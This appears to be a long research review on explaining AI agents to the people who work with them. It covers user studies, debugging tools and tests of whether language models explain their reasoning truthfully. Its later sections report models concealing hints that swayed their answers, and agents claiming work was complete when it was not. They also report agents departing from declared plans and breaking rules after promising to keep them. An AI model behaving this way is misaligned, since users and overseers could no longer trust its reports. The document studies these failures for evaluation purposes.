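The results may have been weak because the explanations contained the wrong information. The Overcooked messages gave the agent's current job, but not how long it would take or what the person could usefully do in the meantime. The family planning task fits this account because the program supplied exactly what people were missing. The benefit of editing the tree also fits, if people lacked a way to change the agent's behaviour.

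The explanations may also have come at the wrong time. In the Overcooked study, several people who received text messages said they hadn't noticed them until later rounds. In the study by Paleja and colleagues, people saw the tree between rounds and had to remember it when it became relevant. In both studies, the explanations didn't reliably reach people while they were deciding what to do.

The Minecraft researchers favour a different account, in which explanations took more of experts' attention than their benefits justified. Experts were slower with explanations and slower still with more of them, which supports this account. But it can't explain everything, because looking at a tree between rounds takes no attention away from cooking, and doing so didn't raise scores either. In the Overcooked study with messages, people also reported about the same mental workload with and without the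 messages.

Alternatively, participants may have understood the agents without explanations. The Minecraft agent had a few simple jobs, all of which the researchers had described to the participants. They had also designed it to be helpful, so an experienced player could probably guess what it would do. Under model reconciliation, explaining an agent that people already understand should have little benefit.

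This last account seems the most likely for the experts in Minecraft, together with the attention that explanations take up. If someone learns nothing new from an explanation, the time they spend reading it is wasted. Novices had more to learn about the agent but were also busy, which could explain why they gained from a short message and not from a tree.

Researchers could separate these accounts by making the agent do something unexpected at known moments, such as stopping wood deliveries because a path had collapsed. One group would get explanations only at those moments, another would get them all the time, and a third would get none. If explanations helped only after a surprise, earlier studies probably used agents that were too easy to understand. If explanations didn't help even then, their content would be the more likely problem.

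### Explanations that people can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who worked on *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, later proposed a simpler theory in a paper called *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation of an AI's advice is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Describing how the AI reasoned doesn't help unless it makes the answer easier to check. They add that most decisions can't easily be checked, whatever kind of explanation the AI gives.

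An explanation can make an AI's solution to a maze easier to check. Finding the way out may take several minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If the AI instead says that a book review is positive and highlights the word "charming", the reader still has to read the review to find out whether the writer was being sarcastic.

The theory fits the results from advice tasks well. In the study by Silva and colleagues, explanations supported wrong suggestions as well as right ones, so a sensible-sounding explanation was no evidence that the answer was correct. The theory also fits the study by He and colleagues, if we add that checking takes effort. Their participants could verify each step, but they did so less as they got tired. For someone who works with an agent all day, being able to check an answer isn't enough if checking takes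 too long.

Fok and Weld were writing about advice, so their theory fits shared work less well. When the Minecraft agent displayed "Chop Birch Wood", there was no answer for anyone to accept or reject. The message may have helped novices because they could leave the birch to the agent and do something else. A partner therefore has at least two uses for an explanation: to decide whether the agent is right, and to decide what to do while it works.

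The hospital robot's message, "bed in corridor", could serve both purposes, but the nurse has to leave the ward to check it. If the screen also showed the robot's camera picture, with no highlighting, he could check the message in a second or two. If the lens were smeared, he would see a grey blur instead of a bed.

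## Interviews and field studies of engineers and users

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations and concluded that most of the explanations organisations were using at the time went to their own engineers.

About twenty of these people were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. Most struggled to debug their models. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which inputs they could drop, and some also needed reasons to give to customers or auditors. The other thirty or so described how their organisations already used explanations. Engineers mostly used them to check, before release, whether the features a model relied on made sense.

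Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations, six of which were feature attributions. Five of the eight went to engineers. The other three went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, who use a model's output in their work and so are closer to people working with an agent than to people debugging one. None went to the person whose loan or insurance was at stake.

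Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to outsiders. The explanations often disagreed with what domain experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a spurious pattern. An engineer can treat such a disagreement as a clue, but a customer would learn only that the bank's reasons look odd. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some might have revealed private training data. Many organisations also hadn't worked out why they wanted explanations. One scientist said explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups".

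These interviews are better evidence of who received explanations than of who needed them, because the interviewees were executives, engineers, researchers and professors. Most organisations in the second group also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where some of the study's researchers worked, so they were probably more interested in explanation than the average company.

For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 people who build article recommendation systems at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. They based some of their questions on those of Bhatt and colleagues. Seven of the organisations tailored recommendations to each reader, but even these rarely made explanation a priority, because daily operations came first. This fits the earlier finding about end users, but it suggests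 that explanations haven't become a routine tool for engineers either, at least in news. A poor recommendation does a newspaper little harm, whereas a bank has to justify its models to auditors. Some of the news organisations had built visual tools to help engineers and newsrooms talk to each other. Like the nurse, journalists work with a system that someone else repairs.

Even when developers write explanations for users, they may do it badly. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes two experiments in which 194 participants in a graduate course designed explanations for a medical device that diagnoses an eye disease. Most produced explanations that nurses and patients would not have understood. Enforcing a written policy made participants follow it somewhat more closely but did little to improve the explanations. The participants were students, but like many professional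 developers, they had training in machine learning and software engineering. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running case study in a clinic, warns that users may reject a technically sound system if its developers never find out what explanations they need.

### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from one

Interviews can show that engineers use a tool for debugging, but not whether it helps them find more faults. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) tested this with 21 people, most of them computer science students. They used two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, to examine a model that predicts California house prices.

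Weber had planted two faults in the data. He altered the income figures for some of the expensive areas and swapped the labels of two inputs, longitude and the number of households. Latitude then appeared to matter a great deal and longitude hardly at all, which makes no sense for the location of a house. Participants felt they understood the model and were confident in it, but only two found a fault using SHAP, and only one using LIME.

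Weber points out that neither method is a dedicated debugging tool, and more experienced engineers might have done better. Still, in interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, attributions like these were the most common type of explanation, and engineers used them to check models. In a separate survey of 17 people, half of the experienced developers thought LIME and SHAP helped at least somewhat in finding faults.

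Weber also asked 116 people about 14 kinds of software, some with AI and some without. Those with little affinity for technology wanted explanations of ordinary programs, such as email and file managers, as much as explanations of AI. So people who ask for an AI system to explain itself may simply find software confusing.

### One failed question in two interfaces

Developers of language-model agents mostly debug by reading text. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Epperson, Fourney and colleagues interviewed five developers at Microsoft who build teams of agents. Such a team can exchange 50 to 100 messages or more on one task, including the results of web searches and programs. The developers saved everything to a text file and read it afterwards. They wanted to stop the agents midway and retry from the last point where things were going well. They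 complained mainly about messages and settings rather than the network's activations, which developers often can't inspect because another company runs the model.

Epperson and colleagues then built AGDebugger, which lists the agents' messages, lets a developer edit them, and restarts the agents from that point. They tested it on two questions that a team of five agents had answered wrongly. One asked how many at-bats (official turns at batting) the New York Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 season. The team included an Orchestrator, which made the plan and gave instructions, and a Web Surfer, which operated a browser. After 71 messages and more than 6,000 words, the team gave a wrong answer instead of the correct one, 519.

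Six people read through the failed runs to find the errors. One problem was that the Orchestrator's instructions were too vague. A developer who suspects this can find the message that asks the Web Surfer to identify the player with the most walks and give his at-bats. She can then change it, as one participant did, to tell the Web Surfer to sort the table by walks and report the at-bats in the first row. AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message, so it can return the Web Surfer to the page it was on. If the agents now answer 519, the vague instruction was probably at fault, but she should repeat the run a few times because a language model can respond differently to the same message.

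*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lets end users work with an adapted version of this team. The run below is invented, but it matches how the interface works.

A user types the same baseball question. The Orchestrator proposes a plan in plain language, perhaps "find the 1977 Yankees batting statistics" and "report the at-bats of the player with the most walks". The user can edit the plan, and the agents start only after he accepts it. While they work, he sees the current step and a live view of the browser, and he can take over and sort the table himself. Magentic-UI also asks for approval before actions that may be irreversible, such as a payment. This wouldn't help here because looking up a number is harmless. At the end he gets an answer and can open each step to see what the agents did. Cocoa, a similar system for scientific research, also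 starts with a shared plan and lets either the person or the agent carry out each step.

The developer and the user would have different chances of noticing three of the errors that participants found:

| Error | What the developer can see | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction didn't mention sorting the table | The exact message to the Web Surfer | A plan step that doesn't mention sorting |
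| The Web Surfer misread the table | Its report and its internal notes | The table itself, in the live browser |
| The agents gave a famous player's figure instead | The messages in which they settled on him | A plausible number in the final answer |

The most important difference between the developer and the user is whether they already know the answer. Participants who used AGDebugger had the right answer in front of them, as a developer working through test questions usually does. The user asked because he didn't know. If the agent gives him the figure for a more famous player than the one he asked about, he may see nothing wrong on the screen, and he has to decide whether checking is worth the effort.

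People found it difficult to repair a failed run even when they had the right answer and a full record. The six who looked for errors spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried a change. They described the errors just as well with a simpler version of the tool that couldn't reset the agents, although five of the six preferred the full version. Eight other people then tried to correct one of the two failed runs. Only two got the agents to produce the right answer, and both had changed messages near the beginning of the run.

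Some participants failed because they didn't know how the agents worked. They told the Web Surfer to visit three websites before replying, but it could handle only one task per instruction. People working with an agent also need to know its limits, because a user who edits a plan could easily make the same mistake.

When Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play a user who had notes on how to solve each question, the agents' success on a set of similar questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. This shows that good advice can help agents a lot, but it is little evidence of whether the display helps a person give that advice.

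### What users of agents ask for

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each person ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. All had some familiarity with agents.

Many participants edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add preferences that the agents couldn't have known. Three were disappointed when the agents didn't take their changes into account. Participants wanted to approve payments, but half of them thought they didn't need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. Several wanted the agents to ask more questions when a request was vague.

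Participants didn't want to follow everything the agents did. Three found the agents' written reasoning too long, and one said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". But people who look away have to catch up later. Some found catching up easy because of the summaries, while others couldn't tell what had happened. Two suggested a short overview of where each task stood.

The participants differed in how much they checked. One reviewed the code and all the screenshots, while another only glanced at the results. A third noticed that the agents weren't taking ticket prices from the aquarium's official website, but said "I'm just gonna trust it." This participant already had enough information from the display to catch a possible mistake, so a clearer explanation might not have changed anything.

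Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who build and use teams of agents. The employees compared these teams to groups of human specialists, such as the trades on a building site. They complained of agents that repeated the same steps without making progress, and of errors that spread from one agent to the next. To trace such errors, they wanted to see how agents influenced each other as well as what each one did. One employee suggested showing the agents' exchanges as a group chat or a diagram.

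Naik and colleagues report that technical users wanted detailed control and a record of the exchanges between agents, while non-technical users preferred guided steps and simpler oversight. This is weak evidence for a distinction between debugging and collaboration, because all the participants, eight technical and five non-technical, took part in developing agents. The non-technical participants were people such as product managers and designers. The paper also twice describes one participant as a technical user, although its table lists that person in a non-technical role. Another participant in a non-technical role wanted developers to see the agents' "inner workings". People's needs may depend more on what they are doing than on their job title.

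Much of this evidence comes from Microsoft. All the participants in the studies by Epperson and colleagues and by Naik and colleagues worked there, and Microsoft researchers built Magentic-UI and ran its study. Naik and colleagues contacted 18 people outside the company, but only one replied, and they left that person out. People who have never used an agent may need different explanations and may not know what to ask for.

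Studies of users' mental models are also hard to compare. In their workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) point out that some researchers interview people, others ask them to draw the system, and others test whether they can predict what it will do. These methods can give different results, as they did in the tank game when people described the agent and predicted its actions.

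### When the partner is also an engineer

A programmer who works with a coding agent could use either kind of explanation. She can read every line the agent changed, run the program, and open the record of what the agent did. But when she reviews a change, she first wants to know whether it belongs in her project, and reading the full record is a slow way to find out.

Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, complains that coding assistants often explain what their code does but not why it suits the project. She gives a hypothetical example in which some refunds fail because a payment program receives an empty value. An agent adds a check for such values, and its explanation covers four things:

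- the earlier change that introduced the fault;
- the test that now guards against it;
- the project rule that the repair follows;
- an assumption that the programmer has to confirm, namely that no other part of the program has a good reason to leave the payer's identity empty.

The last item is probably the most useful. Suppose the shop lets guests buy without an account, so their payments have no payer identity. The programmer knows this but the agent doesn't. If she can see the agent's assumption, she can reject the change in seconds. If she had only the code, she would see the new check but might not think of guests. This is close to model reconciliation, except that here the agent's beliefs need correcting.

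She can check the other items herself by opening the earlier change and running the test. But a passing test is weaker evidence if the agent wrote it, because the test may rest on the same mistaken assumption. Melo raises a similar concern about using one agent to review another's work, since agents built on the same model may miss the same errors.

Sometimes the programmer does need to debug the agent. In Melo's project, amounts of money have to use a special number format that avoids rounding errors. If the agent keeps using ordinary decimals, an explanation of each change won't solve the problem. Melo needs to know whether the agent never read the rule, read it and lost track of it, or followed an older version. To find out, she needs a record of the agent's instructions and the files it opened. She has then moved from reviewing the agent's work to debugging the agent, perhaps within ten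 minutes.

She also needs to know some things before the agent changes any code. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a `.gitignore` file, which lists files to leave out of a project's version history, often ones that contain passwords. A programmer may believe a coding agent can't read the listed files. If she is wrong, the agent may send the passwords to the company that runs the model. An explanation after the change would come too late, and being an engineer doesn't protect her from this mistake.

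Melo presents her ideas as proposals to test. One experiment would give programmers the same change with and without the reference to the earlier change and the test, then measure how long they took to decide and whether they decided correctly. Correctness matters as well as speed because a programmer might approve a harmful change in ten seconds if the explanation sounded competent. Asking programmers whether the explanation helped wouldn't show whether it did. In an earlier study that Melo cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that it was secure.

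## Tests of whether language-model agents explain themselves truthfully

Suppose the hospital replaces the robot's route planner with a language model, which reads staff messages and camera reports and decides where the robot should go. The nurse can now ask about the robot's goal, its reasons and its next step, and get answers in ordinary words. If those answers are true, they provide most of what a person working with the robot needs.

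Researchers test different kinds of statement in different ways. Before it acts, a model may write a *chain of thought*, step-by-step reasoning that ends in a decision. Afterwards, it may explain what it did and why. It may also state a plan or make a promise, which anyone can compare with its later behaviour.

### Adding a hint to a question

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by changing something in the prompt and observing the effect. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can take its answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalize it in its chain of thought. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer can't have depended much on the written steps.

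Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the now standard test to 12 models with publicly available weights:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Pick a wrong answer, say D, and ask again with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is D.
3. If the model switches to D, count the hint as having influenced it. Otherwise, set the case aside.
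4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

A faithful chain of thought would give the professor's opinion as a reason for choosing D, while an unfaithful one would argue for D from the facts of the question without mentioning that opinion. The *faithfulness rate* is the share of cases in which the model acknowledges the hint, out of those where the hint influenced its answer.

The six kinds of hint come from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that in that paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In Young's own tests, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%.

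This doesn't show that models have become more honest. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. He thinks this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge had a broader idea of what counts as acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. His results also depended on who did the judging. He had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the cases, and separately used a keyword search with a panel of three other language models for the unclear ones:

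| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

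The keyword search and Sonnet's results differ most for the professor hint. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a chain of thought can mention him without relying on him. Since two ways of reading the same text can give results 43 percentage points apart, it makes little sense to quote one percentage as a measure of a model's honesty.

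According to Sonnet, models were least likely to acknowledge hints that put social pressure on them. If the same is true of agents, then when a nurse mentions that he thinks the lift is broken, the agent may plan a route that avoids it and give a reason that doesn't mention his remark. The nurse could then take the plan as independent confirmation that the lift is broken.

An engineer who opens the full reasoning also has a much better chance of finding what really influenced the answer than a user who reads only the answer. In a rougher count based only on keywords, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because there is little reason for a final answer to a multiple-choice question to repeat everything in the reasoning.

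*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts without planted hints, since real prompts usually lack them. For example, it checked whether a model gave the same answer to two opposite questions, such as "Is A taller than B?" and "Is B taller than A?" A model might answer "yes" to both, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, although this finding comes largely from adversarial tests.

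### From reasoning to action

Even if a model's reasoning is incomplete, its partner may only need to know what it has decided. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested separately whether an agent's decision follows from its reasoning and whether the agent carries out that decision. The agents played Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can check each step.

The agents almost always did what they had decided. When they wrote their decision on a labelled line, their action differed from it 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" had put the mismatch at 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite, but it often mistook an option that the agent had mentioned and then rejected for the agent's decision.

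Haiku's decisions often didn't follow from its reasoning. In one hand, it estimated its chance of winning at 42% and wrote that it needed 16.7% to justify matching the bet. It also wrote down its rule, which was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 5 percentage points. The rule therefore required a raise, but Haiku only matched the bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of 218 such errors, 217 were too cautious. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the share of decisions with this error fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

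So a partner could have relied on Haiku's announced move, but predicting it from Haiku's numbers and rule would sometimes have failed. Consistency is also a weaker property than faithfulness. In the hint test, the reasoning, the answer and the final choice can all agree on D even when the professor's hint caused all three.

### Reports of finished work

A log of an agent's actions can often show whether its report of what it did is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported fixing a database with missing tables, although the routine it had written to set up the tables discarded every command it should have run.

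In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents asked to review sets of files left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted in runs with such claims than in runs where they opened every file.

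*AgentSWE* (2026) suggests that agents' admissions of failure are more reliable than their claims of success. In its tests of agents' ability to create and improve other agents, nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed that something was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its final program produced the required output in two test cases, but it had never run that version, so it had no basis for the claim even if the program worked.

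Other results are more encouraging. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested coding agents on small jobs with a tempting shortcut that would make the job look finished. In 12 runs, most of the 14 set-ups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, though Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The agents differed more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along every time without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code never did. Long reviews may have produced so many misleading reports because they give an agent more chances to skip something than short jobs do.

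A log is less useful for checking reasons. It can show that the hospital robot took the long route and that the camera detected a bed, but not whether the model chose that route because of the bed.

### Plans and promises

A plan is easier to test, since an observer can wait and see whether the agent follows it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans for tasks on websites, in software projects and in a simulated household. The models then carried out the tasks one action at a time. They could see the plan, but nothing forced them to follow it. A program checked whether the agent completed, in the stated order, all the steps that the program could match, and it allowed extra actions in between.

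On three of the four benchmarks, the agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 42% to 68% on the fourth, WebArena. They kept to long plans least often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps.

The measure is strict because a single skipped step counts as a failure, and an agent sometimes should change its plan, such as when it finds a closed door. But a partner who has arranged their own work around a planned step needs to be told when it changes. The Overcooked agent, for example, announced one job and did another. Oota and colleagues also built programs that force the agent to follow the kind of plan it has chosen. The programs raised success from 48% to 92% in the simulated household and from 36% to 44% on the software tasks. In the household,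 though, the best method tried several plans and kept the most promising result, so the gain probably didn't come only from sticking to a plan.

Promises can be even less informative. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents whether they would follow their rules, then put them under pressure to break them. The agents made strong commitments in every run but broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. These rates are fairly low, but the promises don't help anyone tell which runs will break the rules. The paper suggests that more specific questions, such as what the rules require in a particular situation, might be more revealing.

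*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent has no means of keeping. If an agent tells the nurse it will let him know when the insulin is back in stock, but the agent stops running when the conversation ends, he will wait for a message it can't send.

### Whether prediction is enough

If a partner mainly wants to know what an agent will do, an explanation that predicts its behaviour might be good enough, even if it doesn't identify the cause. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where they argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

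Suppose a model decides from a short description that a patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and a description of another patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It predicts what the first model will say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides:

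gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% of the possible improvement. The paper tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved accuracy on average across five predictors, with gains between 11% and 37%.

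The researchers also think their test will stay useful longer than the hint test, which only works while hints can still sway a model. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

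Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The original explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the predictive value remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's workings. An explanation can therefore predict well without describing what produced the answer.

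Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *From Plausible to Actionable*, that a fluent but false explanation is dangerous. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and that, when the stakes are high, it may mislead people more than no explanation would. They cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They also want a further step to verify the result when a language model puts the output of another explanation method into words.

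They are also sceptical of tests that alter the input, because a model may change its answer because of a comma, or rely on its training and give the same answer after the relevant information is removed. They suggest people treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate, rather than as a report of how the model reached its decision. That could work for a doctor who has the patient's test results in front of her, but it is less useful to the nurse, who can't see the corridor and so can't evaluate an argument about it.

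### A true account with a false "because"

Suppose the hospital's language model sends the robot by a route that takes nine minutes instead of four. The nurse reads, "There is a bed in the short corridor, so I'm taking the long route. I'll be there at 12:09." There is a bed in the corridor, and the robot arrives at 12:09, but the robot can get past a bed. The model chose the long route because of an instruction from last week to keep out of the corridor while painters were working there. The painters have left, but nobody has deleted the instruction.

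An engineer could discover this in much the same way as in the hint test, by running the model with and without each possible cause:

| Old instruction | Bed in the corridor | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Long |
| Present | Removed | Long |
| Deleted | Present | Short |
| Deleted | Removed | Short |

The route depends on the instruction and not on the bed. The nurse doesn't have this table, so he makes his decisions on the basis of the message:

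| The nurse's decision | What happens |
|---|---|
| Whether to wait or walk to the pharmacy | He decides well, because the arrival time is right |
| Where to meet the robot | He decides well, because the route is right |
| Whether to move the bed | He moves it, and the next delivery still takes nine minutes |
| When to request an urgent dose after moving the bed | He allows four minutes, and the dose arrives five minutes late |
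| Whether to overrule the detour | He accepts it, although he would have cancelled an outdated instruction |
| Whom to tell | He complains about parked beds, and the instruction stays in place |

The false reason does no harm as long as the nurse only fits his own work around this delivery. It leads to worse decisions when he tries to change the robot's behaviour, plan for later deliveries or get the problem fixed. He also can't discover that the reason is false by looking round the corner. When a smeared lens caused the detour, looking would have shown him an empty corridor, but here he sees a bed and trusts the message more.

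The message would do well on a test of prediction if both the bed and the instruction were present in every case, but it would fail if someone removed the bed. Mayne and colleagues' method changes details of the case, so it could catch the error only if the bed was one of those details. A partner also tends to create new cases by acting on what he has read, as the nurse does when he moves the bed.

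For decisions like these, Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to be right that the reason has to be true. But the message as a whole isn't worse than no message, because the nurse needed the route and the arrival time. A designer could keep those and leave out the reason until someone has tested it.

### Checking an account against the model's internals

Rerunning an agent under different conditions takes time, and nobody can try every possible cause. Researchers have therefore started to look for signs of unfaithful reasoning inside the model. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used *probes*, small programs that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied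 after the reasoning was complete did better.

A probe can classify reasoning as unfaithful without showing where it went wrong. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to show where as well. Their method translates each layer's activity into words as the model writes, so researchers can follow how an idea emerges and whether it reaches the output. A classifier then uses features of these traces to detect unfaithful reasoning.

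*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) bears on the dispute in another way. For each word in a model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged over a thousand prompts to separate a general readiness to use the word from the word's role in one text. They could then list the words a model was ready to produce at a given moment, including ones it never wrote. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done".

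They conclude that a model can report and reason with only a small set of its internal representations, and that much more processing happens outside this set. If so, a model could accurately describe everything it is able to report and still leave out part of the cause of its behavior, which supports the demand for internal checks. The method can also reveal concepts that a model uses but doesn't mention, such as its recognition that it is being tested. But they also find that the same representations serve both reporting and deliberate reasoning, which gives some support to the view that models' accounts contain real information about the models.

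The researchers call their method approximate and incomplete, partly because it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. If the hospital's engineer found "bed" on the list but not "painters", she couldn't rule out the old instruction. She would still have to delete it and see whether the route changed. The list would be most useful for deciding what to delete first. The nurse wouldn't want to read the list, but he would benefit from a short note on his screen saying that nobody had confirmed the reason for the detour.

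### Learning about the model by talking to it

In the conversations that Kim and colleagues call agentic interpretability, the model would act like a good teacher and also offer explanations the user hadn't thought to ask for. For instance, if it detected that the nurse was planning around parked beds, it might tell him that the robot can get past them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a cooperative model, and that even a cooperative model has little understanding of why it does well on some tasks and badly on others. They also say that a model's picture of its user may change the model's behaviour in unwanted ways. As with model reconciliation, that picture could be used to find explanations the user will accept.

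Conversations are also hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* argues that the resulting interpretation depends on the path the conversation took, which makes it hard for others to reproduce. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which people could check and discuss. A summary would help them find disagreements, but it could also repeat a false reason in a neater form.

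One suggested test for models that might deceive combines conversation with inspection. Researchers would question a model while changing parts of its network, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. If the model's explanation didn't match the effect of the change, the researchers would know it was an error or a lie. The test is so far only a proposal, and a nurse working with an agent couldn't run it during a shift.

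He could, however, use another of their suggestions and ask the model what it would do in a different situation. If he asks, "Will you take the short corridor next time if I move the bed?" and the model says yes, he can test that prediction. If he moves the bed and the robot takes nine minutes again, he knows that the bed wasn't the reason and that he should call the engineer.
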